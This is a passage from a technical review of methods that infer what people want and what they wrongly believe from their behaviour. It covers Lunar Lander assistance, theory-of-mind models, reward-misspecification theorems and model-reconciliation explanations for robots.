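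These tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they used far more data than a person could provide. The simulated users gave 1,000 demonstrations for each training task, and the arrow-key test had 49 tasks.

A false belief does not always distort the inferred reward much. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often their moves would go astray. The error in the inferred reward depended more on how much the false belief changed the demonstrator's behaviour than on how wrong the belief was. For example, a driver's false belief that A is closed has little effect on the inferred reward if the driver would have taken B anyway.

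### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues call their way of correcting a user's actions internal-to-real dynamics transfer. When the user presses a in state s, the system takes the action whose real effect is closest to the one the user expects:

chosen action = the b that minimises D(T(s, a, ·) ‖ T_real(s, b, ·))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The system does not need the user's reward function for this, because it only has to infer the next state the user wants.

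Reddy and colleagues tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player gave five demonstrations for each of nine possible landing sites, which served as the training tasks. The game's physics depends on seven settings, including engine power and game speed. The method compared 100 random combinations of these settings to find physics under which people's play would have been closer to optimal.

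It found that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. This fits how they played without help, when they seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground.

Each participant played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the order varied between participants. With assistance, they landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also rated their agreement with a set of statements from 1 to 7:

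| Statement, in paraphrase | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I avoided crashing | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I enjoyed the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I understood the physics intuitively | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| The game carried out my actions | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| The game carried out my intended actions | 2.75 | 5.25 |

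All these differences were significant except the one for "my actions". So players felt the game followed their intentions better, even though the system replaced some of their key presses.

The study is good evidence that the assistance helped, but weaker evidence that the method identified what the players believed. Assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and simply slowing the game down might have helped too, but the study did not test this. Each participant's assistance also relied on a model fitted to the pooled play of earlier participants. When Reddy and colleagues later fitted a model to each participant alone, they got the same result. The players may have shared one misconception, or 100 combinations may have been too few to distinguish between players.

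The models of internal dynamics were also small. Reddy and colleagues give a limit of seven parameters for continuous tasks (though their arrow-key model lists eight), and say that larger models would need better ways of ruling out wrong explanations. Seven parameters may be enough to describe the physics of a simple game, but not someone's understanding of a kitchen or a computer.

### Learning rewards and dynamics together

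It would be convenient to learn what people want and believe from the same demonstrations, without any tasks where the goal is known. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out a method for this, known as SERD. It has three unknowns: the reward function, the transition function the person believes in, and the real transition function. SERD looks for the combination that maximises

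Σ [log P(a | s; R, T_user) + log T_real(s, a, s′)]

The first term measures how well the reward and the person's beliefs explain their actions. The second measures how well the real transition function explains what happened next.

In their experiments, however, Herman and colleagues assumed that the person's beliefs were correct, so both terms informed a single transition function. The simulated traveller had to cross a landscape where moves succeeded with probability 0.8 in the open and 0.3 in the forest. An expert's long detour around the forest is some evidence that the forest is hard to cross, even if the records contain few attempts to cross it. SERD used such evidence to learn more accurate rewards and dynamics from fewer demonstrations than two earlier methods.

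This advantage disappears if the expert might be wrong about the forest, because the detour then shows only what the expert believes. Reddy and colleagues tested a variant of SERD that learned rewards and internal dynamics together from misguided demonstrations. It did better than chance but much worse than learning the internal dynamics first, which suggests that the tasks with known rewards help a lot.

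Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, study a harder version of the problem, in which the person or animal cannot see everything that matters. They simulated an animal looking for food in two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and each box's colour was an unreliable clue to whether it held any. The animal overestimated how quickly food came and went, and it also had its own penalties for walking and for pressing the button that opens a box.

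The method first estimates what the animal believed about each box at each moment, given the current guess about its assumptions and costs. It then adjusts that guess to make the animal's behaviour more likely, and repeats both steps. After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the truth, but they contained errors that offset each other. The inferred animal expected food to be available more often than the original did, which would make it open the boxes more often, but it also found pressing the button more costly. The two animals behaved almost identically, so predicting behaviour well was not enough to show that the inferred beliefs and costs were exactly right.

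### Bayesian theory of mind

Psychologists have studied how people make the same kind of inference about each other. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he might have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book badly enough to try. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he may just want to use the return box.

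The belief here is about the current state of the world (whether the library is open), whereas Lunar Lander players are wrong about what their actions do. The distinction is not always sharp, because a modeller can treat "route A is closed" as a belief about the state or as a belief that driving onto A leads to a barrier.

The main example in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) is a hungry student who leaves an office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although none was there.

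Their model describes the student with a partially observable MDP, in which a person cannot see the full state and so keeps a probability for each possibility. For a single action, Bayes' rule gives

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

From left to right, the factors describe how the student plans, how he updates his beliefs, what he can see, and what the observer assumed beforehand. The observer can also use the same rule to learn about the world. If the student goes around the building and does not come back, there is probably a truck there that he likes better than the Korean one, even if the observer cannot see it.

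The model closely matched people's judgements in two experiments. In the 2011 study, an earlier version did substantially better than a model that assumed the student knew where every truck was. But both studies compared the model with human observers' judgements of animated figures. They show that the model's inferences are much like people's, and people can be wrong about what someone else believes.

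*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." A language model translates each sentence into logic, and the system then calculates how likely the sentence is to be true given the player's actions. These estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with the ratings of 100 people. A simpler model, which assumed that players always move closer to their goal, reached at most 0.19 because it did not account for detours to collect keys. However, the player in these puzzles always knew where the keys were, so the study did not test false beliefs.

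The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) does use a person's false beliefs about the state. It compares its record of where objects are with an estimate of where the person thinks they are. It lists the objects the person is probably wrong about, and a language model picks those that matter for the person's current activity. The robot can then mention that someone has moved the pan without reporting every other change in the kitchen.

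### Students' misconceptions

Such methods are useful in education because a teacher who knows why a student made a mistake can correct the misconception behind it. In *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012) proposed a way to infer a student's beliefs from the actions they take to reach a goal. In two laboratory experiments reported in *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), the model recovered people's beliefs in a simple environment about as accurately as human observers did. The experiments compared the inferred beliefs with what people actually believed, which is a more direct test than checking whether the model agrees with observers. The 2015 paper also used the model to give feedback in real time and to analyse data from an existing educational game.

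*Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning* (Rafferty and Griffiths, 2014) applied the approach to students' step-by-step solutions of equations. A student may follow a false rule, such as turning 1 + 3x into 4x, or multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which turns 3(2 + 5x) into 6 + 5x. *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback* (Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths) separates these misconceptions from arithmetic errors, such as turning −3 + 5 + x into −2 + x. The distinction matters because a student who made only an arithmetic error does not need another lesson on brackets.

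Algebra is an unusually easy case because students write down the next state they expect. The system still has to distinguish false rules from slips, but it does not have to guess the expected outcome just from the action a student chose. The possible false rules are also few enough to list. Reddy and colleagues point out that the earlier methods for learners need such a list, whereas theirs can also learn continuous quantities such as the strength of inertia.

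### False beliefs behind ratings and corrections

Users can also have false beliefs about the system when they rate it. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. A user who does not know about this problem gives the robot a low rating. A system that takes the rating at face value might conclude that the user does not want the other rooms cleaned.

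The GeReL method infers the user's reward function and their beliefs about the robot from ratings alone. Given a guess about both, it calculates how probable the user would have considered each action the robot took. It predicts a rating equal to the highest possible rating multiplied by the geometric mean of these probabilities. For example, if the robot took two actions that the user would have expected with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the geometric mean is 0.6, so the predicted rating is 60% of the maximum. GeReL adjusts its probability distributions over rewards and beliefs until its predictions fit the ratings.

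Gong and Zhang tested this in a grid with simulated users who thought that the "up" and "down" actions did the opposite of what they really did:

| Method | Error in rewards | Error in beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 |
| Variant of SERD | 16.43 | 0.38 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 0.56 |
| GeReL, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 0.56 |

The two methods that assumed correct beliefs learned roughly the opposite of the true preferences.

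The researchers also asked people to rate a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a robot on wheels, with 12 valid responses in each. People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill coffee while holding an umbrella, although the researchers had made it less likely to. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet. GeReL inferred both differences correctly from the ratings, while the version that assumed people's beliefs were correct wrongly inferred that they cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet. This is encouraging, but it only shows that GeReL found the direction of the differences between two small groups. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that several combinations of reward and belief can fit the same ratings, so the method relies on its starting assumptions to choose between them.

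A larger experiment has since tested whether beliefs about dynamics change people's feedback. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, asked 211 people to help a cartoon elf reach a cookie without falling into holes. Participants read, at random, either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery near the edges. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf move, so they could not learn from the results. They then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to plan again.

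The instructions changed how likely people thought the elf was to slip, and this belief predicted their feedback. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference in this pattern between the three kinds of feedback, so asking for corrections instead of comparisons would probably not solve the problem. But the measured change in belief explained only about 56% of the instructions' effect on feedback for participants who saw pictures of grass, and 33% for those who saw ice. The rest could come from beliefs that a single question about slipping did not capture, or from people following the tone of the instructions.

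Evaluators can also be wrong about what an AI system has done. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling what the evaluator believes about the system's behaviour and using that model to interpret the evaluator's feedback. This could matter more as systems take on work that people struggle to check. They also describe the ambiguity about the evaluator's values that remains even with such a model.

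### When beliefs change

Inverse soft Q-learning and GeReL both assume that the user's beliefs about dynamics stay fixed while the system learns them. This is reasonable for someone who has used a machine for a while and still finds it awkward, but less so for a beginner.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover. Across 144 recordings, players accepted 15 false conclusions about the rules and later corrected 11 of them. One player thought a shape could change length only after entering another shape, then found that clicking on its end was enough. A model that combined all of this player's actions would mix the two beliefs. On 79 occasions, players said they did not understand a rule and offered no explanation, so they may have had no definite belief to infer.

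Simulated users can hide this problem. To test whether assistants can infer false beliefs, Ruan and colleagues instruct a language model to play a user who is sure of a mistaken diagnosis. When a fix fails, the simulated user at first assumes that the same approach needs more effort, which gives the assistant several consistent actions to learn from. Some real users are as stubborn, but others change their minds after the first failure. An assistant that has practised only on stubborn users may keep correcting a belief that the person no longer holds.

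## Why behaviour alone does not reveal the full model

All the methods described so far assume something about how people turn wants and beliefs into actions, usually that people are noisily rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that without such an assumption, a person's behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

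The planner is the process that turns a person's reward function into a policy. It includes everything about how the person decides, including biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. If the planner is p and the reward function is R, the person's policy is p(R). A system can observe the policy but has to infer both p and R, which is a bit like recovering two numbers from their product.

### Four explanations of one policy

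Suppose a driver takes route A in dry weather and route B in the rain, although A is faster in any weather. Here are four explanations:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | Best recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Picks the route with the highest reward | 1 for A when dry and B when wet, 0 otherwise | A when dry, B when wet |
| Anti-rational | Picks the route with the lowest reward | −1 for A when dry and B when wet, 0 otherwise | B when dry, A when wet |
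| Indifferent | Takes A when dry and B when wet, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Either |
| Mistaken | Picks the route that seems fastest, but overestimates the risk of floods on A | Higher for a faster trip | A |

All four explanations predict the driver's choices perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann call the fully rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations degenerate. Anyone can construct them for any policy by copying it into the reward function or the planner.

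More observations would not help, because the argument already assumes that the system knows what the driver would do in every situation. The system also cannot rule out any reward function, because the indifferent planner ignores rewards and would behave the same way if any other numbers replaced the zeros.

The potential harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever the system does, it will fall short under some reward function by at least half the worst possible shortfall. Since every reward function fits the behaviour, the system cannot rule out that reward function.

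### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the data, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy. So a program for any pair that fits is almost a program for the policy, and cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
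2. A degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does, then pick the highest reward".
3. So the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest that fit.

If the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and each of these small additions takes 50, every pair is at least 950 bits long, and the degenerate pairs are at most 1,050.

Similarly, reversing the sign of the true reward function and making the true planner reverse it back leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the pair only a few bits more complex. So a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

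Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main reason is that a realistic planner must include many details about human biases. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture seems plausible to me only to the extent that the policy does not already contain such details. Even if the conjecture is false, the problem of opposite rewards remains.

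The proof also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single character, but only if they already knew the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not solve the problem.

People judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these. A system can still learn what people want, but only if its designers build in some normative assumptions.

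### Ambiguity with a known planner

Some ambiguity remains even if the system knows the planner exactly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when a combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- Scaling: multiplying all rewards by the same positive number.
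- Potential shaping: moving reward earlier or later, by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function of the state.
- Redistribution: changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their average.

For example, suppose a driver can go straight to work or stop at a café on the way, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If we add 9 to the reward for reaching the café and subtract 10 from the reward for driving from there to work, the changes cancel out when the driver chooses a route at home, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. A driver who loves the café and hates the road after it will therefore behave the same way as one who has no feelings about either.

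*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem for rewards that depend on the state and action. With a fixed transition function and discount factor, the system cannot detect potential shaping, however much data it has.

Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, but this does little harm while the environment stays the same, because they all lead to the same advice. In a new environment, they may lead to different advice. Observing people in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 proof that the learned reward is guaranteed to transfer if the transition functions are sufficiently different, even if the system has not fully identified the reward. Observing more environments does not solve the problem when the planner is unknown, since an indifferent planner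 can fit behaviour in any number of them.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

In practice, designers assume a particular planner and get it somewhat wrong, which is called misspecification. Skalse and Abate work out which errors each standard assumption can tolerate:

| Assumed planner | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
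|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisily rational | Any, if the user sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on unpredictability |

The noisily rational assumption can work despite many kinds of random error, but not when a mistake makes an inferior action the most likely one. These results assume unlimited data and count any difference in the best policies or in the ranking as a failure.

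Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also measure the size of the error, on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the discount factor or the transition function is wrong by any amount, none of the standard planners can guarantee an error below 0.5.

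In the café example, suppose the app assumes that γ is 0.9, but the driver's real γ is 0.95. The two reward changes still cancel out in the app's calculations, so it cannot determine whether to include them. For the real driver, they make the café stop worse by 0.5, because 9 − 0.95 × 10 = −0.5. If both changes were 100 times larger, the stop would be worse by 50, and the app still could not detect them.

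A wrong transition function causes a similar problem. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a user believes the floor is slippery and that pressing "right" moves a robot right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the user would press "right" equally often under either. But on a floor with good grip, where the robot always moves straight right, pressing "right" earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

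Small errors in the predicted behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. If two options are worth 0.01 and 0, a noisily rational user with β = 1 picks the first with probability 0.5025. If the values are swapped, that probability is 0.4975. On Skalse and Abate's scale, this reversal is the largest possible error, although it matters little if the user barely cares which option they get.

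All these results are about the worst case, so a single bad example rules out a guarantee. Restricting the possible reward functions can remove the bad examples. For instance, if only one step in a task earns any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best. But the restriction has to be correct, or it will exclude the user's actual reward function.

### When small errors stay small

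Hong, Bhatia and Dragan are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they first prove another negative result. In tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, so a driver might, for example, be much more likely to turn the wheel by 10.37 degrees than by 10.36 or 10.38. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice.

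Under two further assumptions, they prove that

E[‖θ̂ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[D(real policy ‖ assumed policy)]

Here θ\* contains the true reward parameters, θ̂ contains the inferred ones, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving the divergence halves the upper limit on the reward error.

One assumption is that a single set of reward parameters fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, with c measuring its strength. Roughly, this means if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further will not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues think this is natural for many policies, but give a simple navigation task where it fails.

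The limit can be too high to be useful. Hong and colleagues show that when the person has false beliefs about the transition function, the divergence is at most 2|A|R_max / (1 − γ)² times the largest error in those beliefs, where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 800 times that error.

Their experiments went better than this suggests. They simulated people who planned only a short way ahead in grid worlds, and people who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play in Lunar Lander. In each case, small errors in the assumed behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected games from 10 people and trained a model to imitate them. As they moved the assumed behaviour from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred reward fell.

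The only unknown reward parameter in Lunar Lander was the position of the landing pad, so most of the ambiguity that concerns Skalse and Abate was absent. They also object that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well, and that two reward functions can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite ways. The two sets of results are compatible because inference can tolerate small errors when the designer has reduced the user's wants to a few well-chosen unknowns, but there is no such guarantee when the reward could be almost anything.

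Asking for comparisons does not avoid the problem. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the error in the learned reward has one term from having too few comparisons and another from errors in the model of the environment.

### Options the user did not consider

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also has a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

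Suppose a shopper sees only the more expensive of two packets and buys it, but a robot assumes the shopper saw both. If the preferred packet is worth 2 to the shopper and the other is worth 0, a robot that starts with even odds will become 88% sure that the shopper prefers the expensive one. The correct figure is still 50%, because a shopper who sees only one packet will buy it regardless of which they prefer.

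Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids containing lava, with 24 cases of each type. They measured regret, meaning how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options:

| Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's list of options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes extra ones | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
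| No | Includes extra ones | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

Negative regret means the error happened to help. The worst results came when the person had only bad options and chose the least bad. The robot's list of options left out the worse ones and included better ones, so the person's choice looked like the worst available. In one case, the robot concluded that the person wanted a long route through as much lava as possible.

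Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a long list of the options a person might have considered. This makes the worst case less likely, but it does not help in the peanuts example, where the robot's mistake was to include a packet the shopper had not seen. Their simulations also used mostly random lists, so they do not show how often real people overlook options.

### Teaching or just acting

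People often act differently when they know someone is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls a person literal if they only do the task and pedagogic if they also try to teach the robot what they want.

In one example, a robot sees someone walk along a pavement and has to work out whether walking on the grass is also allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take either path, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the person is literal becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic becomes completely sure, which is a serious mistake if they just happened to take the pavement.

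Milli and Dragan prove that treating a teacher as literal is never worse than treating a literal person as a teacher. The proof assumes that both sides want the same result, that the robot responds as well as possible to the person it has in mind, and that teaching helps a literal robot or at least does no harm. It then takes three steps:

1. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because the teaching helps.
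2. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as any other robot, because its assumption is correct.
3. So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

The test used data from 60 people who moved through grids with safe and dangerous colours. Some only collected points, while others also had to show a learner which colours were safe. The literal robot did better with the first group, as expected. It also did slightly better with the people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not significant.

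One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic robot still did better than the literal one, so real people must have differed from the model in other ways too.

Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict actions better but infer goals worse. In their example, one model gives the observed actions four times the probability that another does, but gives the true goals a probability of 0.125, compared with the other's 0.148. Its advantage comes from predicting an action that already reveals the goal, and it does worse on the ambiguous action. This also limits Hong and colleagues' result. Although a better model lowers the upper limit on the reward error, the error itself can still rise.

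### Known goals and stated assumptions

One approach is to watch people in tasks where the system is given the goal in advance, as Reddy and colleagues do to learn internal dynamics. Because the goal is fixed, the behaviour is evidence about the planner alone. Someone has to set up these tasks, and the method assumes that people plan the same way in tasks where the system isn't given the goal. It also assumes that the given goal is the person's actual goal, but a player told to land a spacecraft may prefer to see how fast it can go.

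Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show how much evidence from behaviour depends on assumptions. Alice has a strong hand and calls. She may want to win money and think Bob's hand is weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think his hand is stronger. Watching what she does when she knows his cards would normally show which explanation is right, but this relies on the normative assumption that she is trying to get what she wants.

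Designers can state such assumptions openly so that others can check them, but it is hard to choose one that is weak enough to be true and strong enough to be useful. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines this trade-off for users who are still learning a task. A designer who assumes only that these users' average shortfall shrinks over time generally cannot infer their full preferences, because their behaviour may give too little information about the options they reject. Assuming noisy rationality bounds the error, and the bounds depend on how often the user visits each state. But to fit that assumption perfectly, a user would have to know the exact value of every action, which a learner does not.

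### Learning the biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A system that assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards might instead conclude that they enjoy writing all night, and delete the draft so that they can spend another night writing.

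To avoid choosing a bias in advance, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. They tried two ways of training it:

- With known rewards: train the network on tasks where the system knows the reward, then keep it fixed and adjust the reward function in each new task until the network reproduces the person's behaviour.
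- Without known rewards: first train the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjust the network and the reward functions together.

They tested these methods on 12 kinds of simulated people, including short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones. The table shows how much of the possible reward a system would get by acting on the inferred reward function:

| Method | Average for all 12 | Optimal person | Noisily rational person |
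|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming an optimal person | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Network, assuming a noisily rational person | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| Learned planner, with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned planner, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Learned planner, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning, with no learned biases | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

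Learning the biases did better on average than assuming either standard planner. But because the network only approximated planning, it did more than 9 percentage points worse than exact planning for an optimal person. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. It does for most of the simulated people who acted without random noise, but exact planning did very badly with some of the noisy ones, and on average it did worse than learning the biases.

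The version without a starting assumption is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It predicted the optimal person's actions in new mazes better than any other version, with 72% accuracy compared with 64% for the next best, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

The method also needed 8,000 demonstrations, and when it used known rewards, 7,000 of them came from tasks with known goals. The method assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, although people's habits may differ from task to task. Shah and colleagues did not test it on real people.

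### Asking the user and keeping uncertainty

Some errors are easy to fix by asking the person. Asking "Did you see the cheaper packet?" would settle the question about the peanuts. Freedman and colleagues propose that robots check their list of options with the person when a choice looks unrealistic, but they did not test this proposal.

People's answers about their own wants and mistakes can be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that question order can change the values people report, that people have blind spots about their own biases, and that some change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Answering a question is also a kind of behaviour, so the system still needs an assumption about how answers relate to what people want.

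A system can also keep several explanations and look for actions that suit all of them. If the driver takes B in the rain, the app could mention that A is not flooded. This helps a driver who is mistaken about floods and barely inconveniences drivers who chose B for another reason. But the system can only consider explanations its designers included, and when several fit equally well, how likely it considers each one depends on its starting probabilities. If it gives equal weight to a reward function and its exact opposite, every action has an average value of zero, so it has no reason to prefer any of them.

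Many models of the world can be consistent with an AI system's past behaviour. To predict what the system will do when conditions change, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) identifies the actions the system might take under any of these models. This avoids false confidence, but the range of possible actions may be too broad to act on.

For some purposes, such as training a labelling model, a system does not need to separate wants from mistakes at all.

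## Explaining when the user's model of the system is partly known

To explain a decision, a system needs to know how the user's model of it differs from its own, but many of those differences will not matter to the decision.

*Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) gives the example of Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Fetch can topple over if it moves with its arm stretched out, so it first has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso, which it does in one action. To take a block to another location, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. A user who does not know about these requirements will think that tucking in the arm is a waste of time. The robot can correct this by telling the user that it has to tuck in its arm before it moves.

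### Model reconciliation

Most work on model reconciliation describes tasks more simply than an MDP does. Each action has only one possible outcome, and a goal and action costs replace the reward function. A model is then a list of facts about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs.

Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if the plan does not work in M. Let C\*(M) be the cost of the best plan in M. If π is the best plan in the system's own model, an explanation is a set of updates E to the user's model of the system such that

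C(π, M_user + E) = C\*(M_user + E)

Once the user has heard the explanation, no other plan looks better to them than the one being explained. Each update to the user's model has to agree with the system's own model. This rules out deliberate falsehoods but not honest mistakes, because the system's model may be wrong. The definition also makes the strong assumption that users can work out the best plan in their own model.

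A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of updates that satisfies the equation. The user's model of Fetch lacks three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking in the arm lowers the torso. Adding the first fact alone makes the robot's plan the best one.

But such an explanation can stop working when the user learns more. If the user later hears that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking in the arm lowers it, they will think the plan fails because the robot never crouches. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest one that no further fact from the system's model can undo. For Fetch, it consists of the second and third facts.

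To find a minimally complete explanation, the system searches through possible versions of the user's model:

1. Start with the user's current model and check whether the system's plan is the best plan in it.
2. If not, try every single update that brings the user's model closer to the system's, and check the plan again each time.
3. Go on to sets of two updates, then three, and stop at the first set that makes the plan the best one.

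The search tries smaller sets of updates before larger ones, so the first set that works is also the smallest. Among sets of the same size, it starts with those that update actions in the system's plan or in the plan the user would currently expect.

Each check requires solving a planning problem, and ten differences give 1,024 possible sets of updates. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. Sreedharan and colleagues' explanations contained only one to three updates in eight test problems with ten differences each, but four or five in four delivery problems with five differences each.

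### When some facts are uncertain

The search starts from the user's model, which the system rarely knows exactly. An annotated model allows for this by marking some facts as possible and giving each a probability p. With k possible facts, it represents 2ᵏ candidate models. A candidate's probability is the product of p for each possible fact it includes and 1 − p for each one it omits. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) also uses a probabilistic user model, on the grounds that a single approximate model is more likely to be inaccurate.

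In the main example that Sreedharan and colleagues use, a robot is exploring a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on a map. The robot has to get from point P1 to point P5. It is unsure whether the commander thinks that:

- the passage from P1 to P9 is open;
- the passage from P4 to P5 is open;
- the robot can use its hands;
- clearing rubble requires hands.

These four uncertain facts give 2⁴ = 16 candidate models. The published description and explanation disagree about whether the passage from P1 to P9 is really open. Suppose it is closed, as the explanation implies, and the passage from P4 to P5 is open. The robot would need its hands to clear rubble, but it cannot use them.

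Some invented travel times help to show how the method works. The robot's chosen route takes 10 minutes and does not depend on any of the four facts. The commander might think that there are two faster options:

- Going through P9, which would take 6 minutes if the passage from P1 were open.
- Clearing rubble on the way to P4 and continuing to P5, which would take 8 minutes. For this to work in the commander's model, the passage from P4 to P5 must be open. The robot must also be able to clear rubble, either because it can use its hands or because the job does not require them.

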